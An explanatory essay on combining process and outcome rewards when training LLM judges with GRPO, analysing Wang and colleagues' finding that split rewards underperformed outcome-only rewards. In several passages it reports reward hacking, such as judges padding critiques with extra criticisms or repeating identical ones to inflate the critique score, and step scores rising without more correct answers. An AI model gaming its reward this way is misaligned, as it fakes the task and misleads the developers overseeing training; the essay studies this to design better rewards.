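# Mixing process and outcome rewards across a training set: reward consistency and its effect on learning

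## Process rewards, outcome rewards and how training uses them

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring what it produces. The model writes responses, a rule or a second model gives each response a numerical score, and a training algorithm adjusts the model so that responses like the high-scoring ones become more likely. Developers use it on large language models after the initial training on text, to make them follow instructions and get better at mathematics, programming and other work that takes several steps of reasoning.

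A reward is a number that scores a model's output, and the reward definition is the rule that produces it. An outcome reward depends only on the final answer or verdict. A process reward scores the work leading up to it, such as the reasoning steps or a written critique. Final answers are often easy to check, while judging the work usually takes a person, so developers tend to have process labels for some training examples and only final answers for the rest. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) scored each example with the most detailed reward its labels allowed, and got a worse model than when they used outcome rewards for every example.

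### One step of training

In a training step, the model writes several responses, called rollouts, to a prompt such as a maths problem. The rollouts differ because the model picks each token (a word or part of a word) at random according to a set of probabilities, so only some may reach the right answer. Wang and colleagues sampled eight rollouts per prompt. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), in which DeepSeek researchers introduced the algorithm that Wang's group used, reports 64 per prompt.

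Each rollout then receives a reward, but whether that reward is good depends on the prompt. A score of 0.7 is good on a prompt where the model usually earns 0.2 and poor on one where it usually earns 0.9. The algorithm therefore subtracts a baseline, an estimate of what the model normally earns on that prompt, to get the advantage. Training makes the rollout's tokens more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, and a larger advantage in either direction produces a stronger update.

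The update usually includes clipping, which removes the incentive to change a token's probability by more than a set proportion at once, and a penalty term that keeps the model close to a reference copy of itself. The next step begins with new prompts and the slightly changed model.

Each update adds up the contributions from a batch of many prompts and makes one change to the model's weights. The model uses the same weights for every prompt, so rewards on one part of the training set can alter its behaviour on every other part.

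### What the two rewards measure

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) includes an example chosen to show flawed reasoning from one of its models. The model had to work out how many face masks a man uses every two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. It correctly calculated that he uses six masks a day, but then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" before multiplying six by two to get the correct answer, 12.

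The final answer of 12 is correct, so an outcome reward gives this solution full credit. A process reward that scores each step would credit the first step and give the second a lower score.

The same thing happens when a model's task is to judge other models' writing. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a judge compares two answers about the causes of the French Revolution. Answer A lists several connected causes, and answer B mainly blames the weakness of Louis XVI. The judge called both factually correct and preferred A for its structure. The human annotator also preferred A, but did so because B was inaccurate. The judgement gets an outcome reward of 1 because its verdict matches the human label, but a process reward of 0 because the critique missed B's inaccuracy.

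Lucky verdicts of this kind are much more common in judging than lucky answers are in maths. A judge that guesses between two options will be right half the time, whereas a maths problem has many possible answers. Wang and colleagues checked judges' critiques against human ones and found that 26% of the correct verdicts from Google's gemini-2.5-pro came with a flawed critique, as did 44% of those from a specialised 7-billion-parameter judge. On a standard set of maths problems, right answers with invalid reasoning were very rare.

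A reward's timing is separate from what the reward depends on. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) sorts rewards by whether they arrive once at the end of the response, after each reasoning step, or at every token. Process rewards in mathematics often arrive after each step. The critique score in the French Revolution example arrives only once, after the judge has finished writing, but it is still a process reward because it depends on the critique.

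### The GRPO advantage

Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, is the algorithm from *DeepSeekMath*. It takes its baseline from the rollouts themselves. For a group of rollouts on the same prompt, the advantage of each one is

$$A = \frac{\text{reward} - \text{group mean}}{\text{group standard deviation}}$$

If six of eight rollouts are correct, and the outcome reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.433. A rollout's advantage is its reward minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation, so each correct rollout has an advantage of 0.25 / 0.433 = +0.58 and each wrong one has −0.75 / 0.433 = −1.73. With only an outcome reward, every token in a rollout gets that rollout's advantage, so the nonsensical sentence about days in the face-mask solution would get the same advantage as the correct multiplication before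 it.

The rarer result gets an advantage that is larger in magnitude. If two of the eight rollouts had been correct, the sizes would swap, with +1.73 for a correct rollout and −0.58 for a wrong one. If all eight earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. For a model that solves a problem 5% of the time, this happens in about two thirds of groups of eight. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) reports that, before training, a 1.5-billion-parameter model failed every attempt on 46% of the prompts in the MATH dataset of competition problems and on 83% of those in a harder collection.

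Dividing by the standard deviation also cancels the scale of the reward, so the advantages in GRPO depend on how the rollouts for one prompt compare with each other. In the example, they would still be +0.58 and −1.73 if the reward for a correct answer were 10 instead of 1, or if the gap between the better and worse rollouts were only 0.1.

GRPO can also use step-by-step rewards. In *DeepSeekMath*'s version, the algorithm normalises all the step scores in the group together, and a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores for the steps that end at or after it. An early token therefore gets credit for the good steps that follow it.

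### The contrast with PPO

GRPO modifies Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), and keeps its clipped update but changes the baseline. PPO gets its baseline from a second model, the value function, which is trained to predict how much more reward the policy (the model in training) will earn from a given point in a response. According to *DeepSeekMath*, the value function is typically about as large as the policy, and dropping it saves a good deal of memory and computation.

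The difference matters when prompts have rewards on different scales. If we ignore token-by-token detail and assume the value function correctly predicts the model's average reward of 0.75 on the problem above, a correct rollout has an advantage of +0.25 and a wrong one −0.75. On a second problem with the same success rate but a reward of 10 for a correct answer, the advantages are +2.5 and −7.5, so the second problem has ten times the weight in the update. PPO subtracts a prediction but does not divide by the spread of rewards on each prompt, so these differences in scale carry over to the update. GRPO removes them by dividing by that spread.

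### Where the scores come from

The simplest source of reward is a verifier, a program or model that checks a final answer against a reference. For a maths problem, it compares the model's answer with the known answer, and for a judge model, it compares the verdict with the recorded human preference.

For the many tasks that have no reference answer, developers use a reward model, which is trained to score responses, usually from human preferences or correctness labels. An ordinary reward model outputs only a number, while a generative reward model writes a critique before giving its verdict. A generative reward model may itself be trained with reinforcement learning, which can make the roles confusing. Wang and colleagues, for example, train a judge whose rollouts are critiques with verdicts, and they compute its reward by comparing these with human annotators' critiques and choices.

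Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known use of reward models. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the OpenAI paper on InstructGPT, describes it in three stages. Developers first fine-tune a language model on example responses, then train a reward model on people's preferences between outputs, and finally use PPO to train the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

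Training on learned scores risks reward hacking, where the model raises its score without doing what the score was meant to measure. Agrawal and colleagues saw this when they replaced the verifier with a process reward model, which scores individual reasoning steps. The step scores rose quickly during training, but the share of correct answers barely changed.

### Early comparisons of the two kinds of supervision

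Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind made the first thorough comparison in 2022, using primary-school word problems. A model trained by reinforcement on final answers alone got 23.5% of the answers wrong, and one trained to imitate complete human-written solutions got 22.3% wrong. The models differed more in their reasoning. When the final answer was correct, the outcome-trained model had still made a mistake in its reasoning 19.8% of the time, compared with 11.4% for the imitation-trained model. These last two figures are rough because they change a great deal depending on whether one annotator or two had to spot the mistake.

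Six months later, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, reported a clearer advantage for process supervision on the harder MATH problems. They tested how well reward models could pick a correct solution out of many. The model trained on step labels picked a correct solution for 78.2% of the problems in a held-out set. On questions from recent school and competition exams, it scored 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for the model trained on final answers. Because the two models had learned from different data, the OpenAI team repeated the comparison on a smaller scale with identical solutions, and process supervision again did better. They did not train the solution-writing model with reinforcement learning, so the results show how good the scores are, but not what a model would learn from them.

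Later theory has made the advantage of process rewards look less fundamental. In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) proved that learning from outcome rewards needs at most polynomially more data, in the number of steps, than learning from process rewards. The proof assumes that the training data cover the situations the final model will meet. If they do, any large gap seen in practice probably comes from the algorithms.

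### Partly labelled data, split rewards and combined rewards

None of this work removed the cost of process labels. Uesato and colleagues had 7,118 training problems with known answers. After discarding unreliable annotations, they had step labels for about 7% of those problems (1,560 solutions to 530 problems). Lightman and colleagues collected far more, about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems, and paid annotators to read each solution line by line. Outcome labels for the same problems needed no annotators because a program could check the answers.

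Step labels are also hard to reuse, because each label applies only to the solution the annotator read, and reinforcement learning produces new solutions at every training step. Developers can train a process reward model on the labelled solutions and use it to score the new ones. Alternatively, they can collect data that applies to any rollout, such as a human critique of two responses. An automatic comparison can then measure how well each new critique from the model matches the human one.

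Even so, critiques exist only for comparisons that someone paid to have critiqued. Wang and colleagues assembled 164,062 training comparisons from 13 sources, but only one source, with 36,255 comparisons, included human critiques. The other 78% of the comparisons were labeled only with which response was better.

There are two broad ways to train on a mixture like this. With split rewards, different parts of the training set have different reward definitions. With a combined reward, one definition uses both the process score and the outcome score on every example. Suppose that a correct verdict earns 1 and that a sound critique adds 0.5 when the verdict is correct. (The 0.5 is only for illustration.) A judge would then earn the following:

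| What the judge produces | Split rewards, example with a human critique | Split rewards, example without one | Combined reward, any example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct verdict, sound critique | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Correct verdict, flawed critique | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong verdict | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Rewards are still split if the labelled part of the data uses only the process score as its reward. In either case, a flawed critique lowers the judge's reward on the labelled part but not on the rest. Reward consistency means that the same behaviour earns the same reward wherever it occurs in the training data, so split rewards are inconsistent. A combined reward is consistent as long as the process scores are accurate, but it needs a process score for every example, including those no annotator has seen.

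## The experiment in which split rewards did worse than outcome rewards alone

The experiment with split rewards is a small part of the paper that Wang and colleagues posted in January 2026 and later presented at ICML, a machine-learning conference. They mainly wanted to train better judges using critiques from human annotators. Split rewards were the simplest way to do that when most comparisons had no human critique.

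### What the judge produces

The judge reasons about the two responses at length, then writes a short critique and a verdict in a fixed format. Wang and colleagues use "process" for the critique only, so the longer reasoning before it gets no separate score. The critique score records whether the judge gave the same reasons as a human annotator, unlike step labels in mathematics, which record whether each line of a solution is correct.

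### Right verdicts with the wrong reasons

A judge choosing between two verdicts can guess correctly, so its outcome reward is noisy. Multiple-choice and true/false questions cause the same problem for maths models, and developers usually drop them from the training set or rewrite them so that the model has to fill in the answer. Developers can't rewrite a pairwise comparison that way, because the task is to choose between two responses.

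To measure the noise, Wang's group ran several judges on the validation set of HelpSteer3, a collection of comparisons in which annotators explained their preferences in writing. The quantity they report is

$$P(\text{critique flawed} \mid \text{verdict correct})$$

Among claude-3.7-sonnet's correct verdicts, 33.62% came with a flawed critique, compared with 26.10% for gemini-2.5-pro and 44.24% for RM-R1, the 7-billion-parameter judge. RM-R1 picked the preferred response in about 65% of HelpSteer3 comparisons, so roughly 29% of all its judgements combined a correct verdict with a flawed critique. The corresponding share for gemini-2.5-pro is about 21%.

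A critique counted as "flawed" if gemini-2.5-pro found that it had too little in common with the human critique. A judge that gave a good reason the annotators had not thought of would also fail. The percentages therefore measure disagreement with the annotators' reasons, which is related to guessing but isn't the same thing.

A crude model of guessing gives numbers in the same range as the measured figures. If a judge reliably judges some comparisons correctly and picks at random on the rest, it will have as many lucky right verdicts as wrong ones, so with accuracy $a$ the lucky share of its right verdicts is $(1-a)/a$. The three judges' accuracies on HelpSteer3 give 22% for gemini-2.5-pro, 24% for claude-3.7-sonnet and 54% for RM-R1. The fit is loose, but it makes the measured figures look plausible for a task with two options.

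Wrong verdicts were much less ambiguous because they almost always came with a flawed critique. Wang's group relied on this when they designed their reward.

Training on outcome rewards seems to make the mismatch worse. A separate team at Alibaba, led by a different Wang, split the HelpSteer3 explanations into reasons and counted how many a judge recovered. In one comparison, a user had asked for adverts of at most 100 characters for a product called Tips. The annotators gave four reasons for their preference, including that one response never named the product and went over the limit. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both chose the response that the annotators preferred, but o3 found three of the four reasons and o3-mini found none. Instead, o3-mini praised the preferred response's emoji and its heading, which merely claimed that the adverts were under 100 characters.

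*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also reports that outcome-only training lowered the share of human reasons that the paper's own judge recovered from 25.1% to 21.1%. On creative-writing comparisons with different annotators, the share fell from 23.9% to 16.8%. The judge also compared responses less often after training, as the share of its stated reasons that praised one response without mentioning the other rose from 17.8% to 62.0%.

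Two other groups found changes in the same direction on HelpSteer3 data. In *R-Align* (2026), outcome-only training raised a 14-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 74.1% to 75.5%, while the share of its correct verdicts that rested on bad reasons rose from 40.0% to 46.9%. In *RightDiff*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) started from an 8-billion-parameter model they had already fine-tuned on structured judgements. Its accuracy rose from 74.5% to 75.1%, and the share of verdicts without proper support rose from 10.8% to 22.5%.

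The levels differ a great deal because the teams used different starting models and different standards for what counts as a good reason. But both teams found slightly better verdicts and clearly worse reasons, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the problem.

### How a critique earns its score

Wang's group first tried to score critiques automatically by asking a language model directly whether a critique was accurate. They tested this on 49 critiques they had labelled by hand. Gemini-2.5-pro matched their labels 73% of the time and the cheaper gpt-5-mini only 49% of the time, about the rate expected from random guessing.

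Showing the model a human critique of the same comparison worked much better. With the critique, Gemini-2.5-pro reached 92% and gpt-5-mini 86%, and the researchers chose gpt-5-mini because it cost less. The 86% is uncertain because the test set was small. 42 right answers out of 49 is compatible with a true accuracy from about 73% to 93%.

The scoring model looks only at core arguments, meaning reasons strong enough to settle the choice on their own. It works through the following steps:

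1. It checks whether the judge has made the same point several times, and gives a score of zero if so.
2. It counts the core arguments in the human critique. If the annotator found a fatal error, such as a serious factual mistake, that error is the only one that counts.
3. It counts the core arguments in the judge's critique.
4. It matches the two lists one to one. A match must have the same meaning and also take the same side, so praising response A for its detail doesn't match praising response B for its detail.
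5. It computes precision (the share of the judge's arguments that match), recall (the share of the human's arguments that the judge found) and F1, which combines the two:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

The process score is 1 if F1 is above 0.5, and 0 otherwise. A few cases show where the line falls:

| Human core arguments | Judge's core arguments | Matches | F1 | Process score |
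|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 0.80 | 1 |
| 1 (a fatal error) | 2 | 1 | 0.67 | 1 |
| 1 (a fatal error) | 3 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 |

In the last row, the judge finds the fatal error but still gets nothing, because it added two other arguments that the scoring model counted as decisive. The researchers penalize surplus arguments this severely because their early runs used recall alone, which ignores them, and the judge learned to write as many criticisms as it could. Its reward went up while its benchmark results went down. They added the check for repeated points because, during longer training with F1, the judge began to repeat identical criticisms, and the process reward rose while the outcome reward fell.

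### The reward formula

The full reward for a judgement is

$$R = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the format is invalid} \\ 0 & \text{if the verdict is wrong} \\ 1 + \lambda \cdot R_{\text{process}} & \text{if the verdict is right} \end{cases}$$

where $R_{\text{process}}$ is the 0 or 1 from the critique score and $\lambda$ sets how much a good critique is worth. A wrong verdict earns nothing however good the critique looks. This is outcome gating, which Wang's group call outcome regularization, and they justify it by the finding that wrong verdicts almost always come with flawed critiques.

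The eight-rollout example from the previous section shows the effect on training. Six verdicts were right, and each had an advantage of +0.58. Suppose that three of those six come with a sound critique and that $\lambda$ is 0.5. The rewards are then 1.5 for three rollouts, 1 for three and 0 for two. GRPO turns them into advantages of +0.96 for a right verdict with a sound critique, +0.11 for a right verdict with a flawed one and −1.61 for a wrong verdict. Training still reinforces right verdicts with flawed critiques, but much less than those with sound critiques.

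The process score also lets the judge learn from some comparisons that would otherwise give it no training signal. If all eight verdicts are right but only four come with sound critiques, the advantages are +1 for those four and −1 for the other four, instead of zero for all eight.

The value of $\lambda$ makes no difference in that second case, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels it. It matters in groups with both right and wrong verdicts. Wang and colleagues restrict $\lambda$ to between 0 and 1 but do not list the value they used among their training settings, so readers cannot tell from the paper how heavily the critique counted in those groups.

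### Human critiques on every example

Before splitting the rewards, the researchers checked that the process reward helps when every example has one. They trained two judges on the whole HelpSteer3 training set, in which every comparison has a human critique. The judges started from two small reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. Each run lasted 150 steps, or one pass through the data, and was repeated with outcome rewards only.

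For both models, the version with the process reward pulled ahead after about 70 steps and stayed ahead on the validation set. Wang and colleagues plot this result but do not give the final accuracies as numbers.

Their main training run gives a better idea of the size of the benefit. It used the full training mixture, with human critiques for the HelpSteer3 part and predicted process scores for the rest. Without the process reward, the 7-billion-parameter judge's accuracy on HelpSteer3 fell from 73.8% to 71.3%, and its average over seven benchmarks fell from 63.4% to 61.6%. (The paper prints 64.8% for the first average, but the seven scores beside it average 63.4%.)

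A judge trained with the process reward used 4,436 different adjectives and verbs in its critiques of the validation set, compared with 1,633 for a judge trained on outcomes alone. It also called responses "incorrect" or "unusable" more often, while the outcome-trained judge relied more on words such as "comprehensive" and "clear".

### Five ways to reward a half-labelled training set

For the experiment with split rewards, Wang's group randomly divided HelpSteer3 into two halves of about 18,000 comparisons each. They treated one half as labelled and the other as if it had no human critiques. Because the second half did have critiques, they could also train a judge with human critiques on both halves and see how much the missing labels hurt performance.

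They compared five arms, each with 150 training steps:

- **Outcome rewards everywhere.** The human critiques go unused.
- **Split rewards.** The labelled part uses the full formula with human critiques. The other part uses only the verdict.
- **Offline MetaRM.** The labelled part is the same as with split rewards. On the other part, MetaRM, a model that the researchers trained beforehand to predict the process reward, supplies the critique bonus.
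- **Online MetaRM.** This arm differs from the offline one in that MetaRM keeps learning from the labelled part as the judge changes.
- **Human critiques everywhere.** Both parts use the full formula with real human critiques.

Split rewards did worse than outcome rewards alone in every case, a result Wang and colleagues call "catastrophic". Online MetaRM did better than offline MetaRM and about as well as human critiques in every case.

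The paper shows the comparison as a plot. An appendix gives numbers for three of the arms, but the scores for the outcome-only arm and the arm with human critiques everywhere can only be read off the plot. The appendix calls the split arm "No-MetaRM" because that judge gets a critique score on the labelled part and only an outcome reward on the rest. The table below gives average accuracy over seven benchmarks and includes the two models' scores before they were trained as judges.

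| Training | Qwen-7B | Llama-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.1% | 57.6% |
| Outcome rewards everywhere | plot only | plot only |
| Split rewards | 53.5% | 61.7% |
| Offline MetaRM | 54.9% | 62.7% |
| Online MetaRM | 55.5% | 63.6% |
| Human critiques everywhere | plot only | plot only |

### How large the damage was

Both models became better judges after training with split rewards, by 1.3 percentage points for Qwen and 4.1 for Llama, though they improved less than they did with outcome rewards alone. "Catastrophic" is a strong word for these results.

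The gap between split rewards and outcome rewards alone matters most, but the paper shows it only in a plot. The printed scores suggest an upper limit. Split rewards finished 2.1 points behind online MetaRM for Qwen and 1.9 points behind for Llama. Online MetaRM roughly matched using human critiques for the whole training set, which had beaten outcome-only training in the earlier experiment. If outcome-only training again scored below online MetaRM, then split rewards scored at most about two points below outcome-only training on average.

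A difference of two points is small enough for ordinary variation between training runs to matter. One MetaRM variant that differed from the default only in how fast MetaRM learned scored 1.5 points lower on Qwen. For Llama, split rewards scored lower than online MetaRM on all seven benchmarks, with the largest gap, 4.6 points, on a test of general instruction following. For Qwen, they scored lower on six, and the seventh was practically a tie. This consistency makes a fluke in the test questions unlikely, but all seven scores for a model come from the same training run, so they cannot show how much a second run would differ.

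The experiment's design rules out some simple explanations. The two parts were random halves of a single dataset, so their topics, annotators and difficulty differed only by chance. Wang and colleagues nonetheless summarize the result as a warning about giving different rewards to different datasets. All five arms also trained on the same comparisons for the same number of steps. The split arm had more information to learn from than the outcome-only arm, which received none of the critiques.

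Using critique scores on half the data made the judge worse than using none, but using them on all the data made it better. This is odd because scores too noisy to be useful should have done the most harm when used on all the data, and if the scores were useful but scarce, using them on half should have brought some of the benefit.

Random halves are also an easier case than most developers face. In the full training mixture, the comparisons without critiques came from other sources and included mathematics, code and safety data. Wang's group did not try split rewards on that mixture, so their experiment does not show whether the harm would grow when the labelled and unlabelled examples look different.

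### The authors' explanation

Wang and colleagues explain the result in one sentence: "We attribute this to conflicting reward signals that undermine reward consistency." They do not define reward consistency or return to it later. The explanation fits the ranking of the arms, since the arm with the most obvious difference between its two halves did worst. MetaRM reduces that difference without quite removing it, because its predicted bonus can take any value from 0 to $\lambda$, while the bonus from a human critique is either 0 or $\lambda$.

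The researchers did not test the explanation directly. They could have checked whether separate updates from the two halves pulled the model's weights in opposite directions, but they report no such check. They also report no repeated runs with different random seeds, which would show whether a gap of this size is reliable. They tried only the 1:1 split, so the experiment doesn't show whether the harm peaks when the halves are equal or also appears when a tenth of the data has critiques. They don't give separate critique scores for the two halves, which could have shown whether the judge learned to write good critiques on one and careless ones on the other.

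"Conflicting" is also not quite the right word for the two rewards as written, because they never rank two judgements in opposite orders. Both score every right verdict above every wrong one. They differ only among right verdicts, where one gives a higher score for a sound critique and the other scores them all the same. If the two halves did work against each other, the conflict must have come from how training uses the scores.

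## Why two reward definitions might interfere

The reward formula and the GRPO advantage formula together determine how strongly training reinforces each judgement, so arithmetic can show whether the two halves of the data conflict. Wang and colleagues did not publish this calculation, and the advantages, averages and predictions here are inferences from their formulas, not experimental findings.

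### A flawed critique in the two halves

Suppose a judge writes eight judgements of one comparison. Four have the right verdict and a sound critique, two have the right verdict and a flawed critique, and two have the wrong verdict. Let λ be 1, the largest value Wang's group allows, so a sound critique doubles the reward for a right verdict.

If the comparison has a human critique, the mean reward is 1.25 and the standard deviation is 0.829. If it has none, they are 0.75 and 0.433. The same eight judgements then have these advantages:

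| Judgement | Number | Reward with a human critique | Advantage | Reward without one | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right verdict, sound critique | 4 | 2 | +0.90 | 1 | +0.58 |
| Right verdict, flawed critique | 2 | 1 | −0.30 | 1 | +0.58 |
| Wrong verdict | 2 | 0 | −1.51 | 0 | −1.73 |

Training makes the flawed critiques less likely when the comparison comes from the labelled half and more likely when it comes from the other half. This looks like the conflict Wang and colleagues had in mind.

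However, a flawed critique with a right verdict receives a reward of 1 in both halves of the training set. Its advantage changes sign because the sound critiques it is compared with receive more in the labelled half, which raises the mean. It is the sound critique whose reward is inconsistent, at 2 in the labelled half and 1 in the other, and training reinforces it in both.

The change of sign also needs particular conditions. A flawed critique with a right verdict has a negative advantage only if the mean reward is above 1, which happens when

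$$\lambda \times \text{number of sound critiques} > \text{number of wrong verdicts}$$

counting only sound critiques that come with a right verdict. In the example, 4 is greater than 2. With three sound critiques, two wrong verdicts and a λ of 0.5, the left side is only 1.5, and training mildly reinforces the flawed critiques in both halves.

By a rough estimate, many comparisons would not meet the condition. After training with split rewards, the Qwen judge was right on 62.4% of the HelpSteer3 validation comparisons. If 44% of its correct verdicts had flawed critiques, as RM-R1's did, about 35% of all its verdicts were correct with a sound critique and 38% were wrong. On an average comparison, even a λ of 1 would be too small to change the sign. The Llama judge was right 71.0% of the time, so under the same assumption the threshold would be a λ of about 0.73.

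The judge will easily meet the condition on comparisons it usually gets right. But if all eight verdicts are right, the outcome-only half gives every judgement an advantage of zero, so it doesn't reinforce the flawed critiques either. Opposite signs are most likely on comparisons that the judge usually, but not always, gets right. Without the value of λ, it is hard to say how many of those there were.

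### Why the two rewards should average out

The judge could not distinguish comparisons that came with a human critique from those that didn't, because the split was random and nothing in the prompt marked the difference. What it learns about critiques should therefore depend on the average reward over both halves.

Let $p$ be the share of otherwise similar prompts that carry the process term. Leaving aside the format penalty, which is the same everywhere, the expected reward for a judgement is

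$$\mathbb{E}[R] = \text{outcome} \times (1 + p\lambda \times \text{process})$$

The split reward is inconsistent from one comparison to the next, but on average it is equivalent to a consistent combined reward with a smaller bonus for a sound critique. For example, if half the comparisons have critiques and λ is 1, a sound critique adds 0.5 on average.

If training subtracted the mean reward without dividing by the standard deviation, this equivalence would hold exactly for the expected update. Bay and Yearick (2026) explain in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that subtracting a baseline that doesn't depend on the response leaves the expected update unchanged, and that subtracting the group mean only rescales it by a constant factor. In the example, averaging the mean-subtracted rewards over the two halves gives +0.50 for a sound critique, 0 for a flawed one and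 −1.00 for a wrong verdict. Subtracting the mean from a single reward of 1.5, 1 and 0 gives the same three numbers.

With GRPO's division, sound critiques still have the highest average, at +0.74, followed by flawed critiques at +0.14 and wrong verdicts at −1.62.

Split rewards should therefore act like a run with a weaker critique bonus. The full bonus improved the judge, and the outcome-only scheme has no bonus, so a partial bonus should give accuracy between the two. Accuracy would fall below both only if it dipped at intermediate values of λ, and the formula gives no reason to expect that. The inconsistency therefore can't explain the result without some further mechanism.

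The averaging argument does leave room for one. It concerns the average direction of the updates, and not their noise or how quickly the judge learns. It ignores the division by the standard deviation, and it assumes that the judge can't tell the halves apart and that the critique scores measure what they should. Each possible explanation would leave a different trace in further runs:

| Explanation | What further runs would show if it were correct |
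|---|---|
| Dividing by the standard deviation distorts the mixture | Split rewards no longer trail once training only subtracts the mean |
| The judge learns two behaviours | Critiques are better on comparisons that resemble the labelled half, and the harm grows as the halves become easier to tell apart |
| The critique score is noisy or open to hacking | Critique scores rise while verdict accuracy falls, and human critiques on every example do at least as much harm |
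| Partial credit slows learning | Split rewards catch up in a longer run |
| The two halves produce opposing updates | Updates from the two halves oppose each other more often than updates from two batches of the same half |
| Split rewards make the updates noisier | The gap shrinks as the batch grows |
| Chance | The ranking changes from one run to the next |

Wang's group report none of these tests for the split run, though some of their other results bear on them.

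### Division by the standard deviation

Bay and Yearick show that dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards is the only step in computing the GRPO advantage that changes what training optimises. In the split run, this division changes how much weight each half of the training set gets.

If $\sigma_c$ is the standard deviation of the rewards with the critique bonus and $\sigma_o$ the standard deviation without it, the averaged advantages match those from a single reward with a bonus of

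$$\lambda_{\text{effective}} = \lambda \times \frac{p/\sigma_c}{p/\sigma_c + (1-p)/\sigma_o}$$

In the worked example, this comes to 0.34, compared with 0.50 from the simple average. A bonus for sound critiques always widens the spread of rewards in a group that also contains wrong verdicts. GRPO divides by that spread, so the labelled half counts for less.

The effect reverses when all eight verdicts are right. Only the labelled half then contributes, and the size of λ makes no difference.

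A closely related bias has made models badly overconfident in another setting. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained models to predict the probability of yes-or-no outcomes that were partly random, such as whether switching off a gene would have a strong effect on a cell. All the rollouts for a prompt shared one observed outcome, much as rollouts in the split run share the presence or absence of a human critique. With GRPO, a 4-billion-parameter model's stated probabilities were off by 29 percentage points on average. Without GRPO's division by the standard deviation, the error was about 4 points.

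Their derivation has the same form as the one above, with each case weighted by one over its standard deviation. But in their task, a high probability scores well if the answer turns out to be yes and badly if it turns out to be no, so changing the weights changes the best prediction. In the split run, the two definitions never rank judgements in opposite orders, so no positive weights can reverse the order they share. Dividing by the standard deviation can therefore make the critique bonus too weak or too strong, but it can't teach the judge to prefer worse judgements.

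Researchers disagree about whether the division helps in general. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) reports that, with graded rewards, models improve faster and reach higher peak rewards without the division, because it gives small differences in quality as much weight as large ones. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) supports the division, arguing that it adjusts the size of the training step to suit each prompt.

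The division seems a poor explanation for a result below both pure schemes, because the run with human critiques everywhere used the same division, which exaggerated small bonuses in the same way, and still finished near the top.

### Telling the two halves apart

A judge that could recognise the labelled half might learn to write careful critiques there and careless ones elsewhere. This is unlikely to have happened, because the halves were random and the judge saw the data only once, so it had almost no chance to memorise which comparisons had critiques. Even if it had learned two behaviours, each would have come from one of the pure schemes, and the average should again fall between them.

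The risk is more realistic in a mixture like the researchers' full training set, where a prompt's subject would often indicate which reward definition applies.

The judge may also have performed worse because it could not tell the halves apart. In *Reward-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Nauman, Cygan and Abbeel (2026) found that a mixture of rewards can help an agent that receives the identity of the current reward as an input. They trained simulated robots, whose rewards usually combine several components, such as progress on the task and a penalty for movement. The robot always acted under its main reward, but about half the training updates rescored its stored experience with other rewards, either by reweighting the components or by using the reward from a related task such as standing or walking.

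Across 23 tasks, the extra rewards improved performance on the main reward by around 10%. Removing the input that identified the reward significantly reduced performance in a test on 18 tasks with ten random seeds. Identifying the reward with a fixed vector, a learned code or a separate output for each reward worked about equally well.

The team also measured how often the gradients from different rewards conflicted. A gradient gives the direction and size of the change that a batch of data would make to the weights, and two gradients conflict if their dot product is negative. The team removed one extra reward at a time to measure its contribution, which ranged from a 5% loss to a 10% gain. Rewards that conflicted more often with the main reward tended to contribute more (a correlation of 0.51), as did rewards that resembled it less.

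This is evidence against treating conflict as harmful in itself, but it applies only partly to the judge. The correlation covers 48 pairs of tasks and rewards and doesn't establish a cause. The gradients came from the network that predicts future reward, which GRPO doesn't have. Small networks gained nothing from the extra rewards. A robot without the identifying input also has to compromise between different tasks, such as running and standing, whereas the judge's two rewards are for the same task, with and without a bonus.

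Still, the study suggests an easy test. Developers could add a short marker to the prompt whenever the critique counts towards the reward. If confusion between the two definitions caused the harm, the marker should remove most of it, and developers could include the marker in every prompt after training. However, the judge might learn to write careless critiques whenever the marker was missing.

### Errors and partial credit in the critique score

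Random scoring errors weaken the bonus in much the same way as missing critiques do. The scoring model matched hand labels about 86% of the time. If it misjudged sound and flawed critiques at the same rate, a sound critique would earn the bonus 86% of the time and a flawed one 14% of the time. The average difference in bonus between them would then shrink from λ to 0.72λ. With critiques on only half the data, it would shrink to 0.36λ, which is weak but still favours sound critiques.

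Hacking could do more damage, because a judge that learns to exploit the critique score may get worse at choosing the better response, as Wang's group saw in longer training. But a judge trained with human critiques on every example has twice as many opportunities to exploit the score, and it did well over the same 150 steps. For hacking to explain the interference, it would have to be worse when only half the examples have critiques, and there is no obvious reason for that.

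Training can also be slow even when the reward ranks every response correctly. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss et al., 2026) studies a model that is much more likely to produce mediocre responses than excellent ones. In one simulation, the best response earned 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all the others −1. Training first concentrated on the mediocre response because it came up so often, and then stalled there. Cutting the mediocre response's reward to −1 made training go straight to the best one. The paper also proves, for a simplified model, that the delay can be arbitrarily long if the best response is rare enough at the start.

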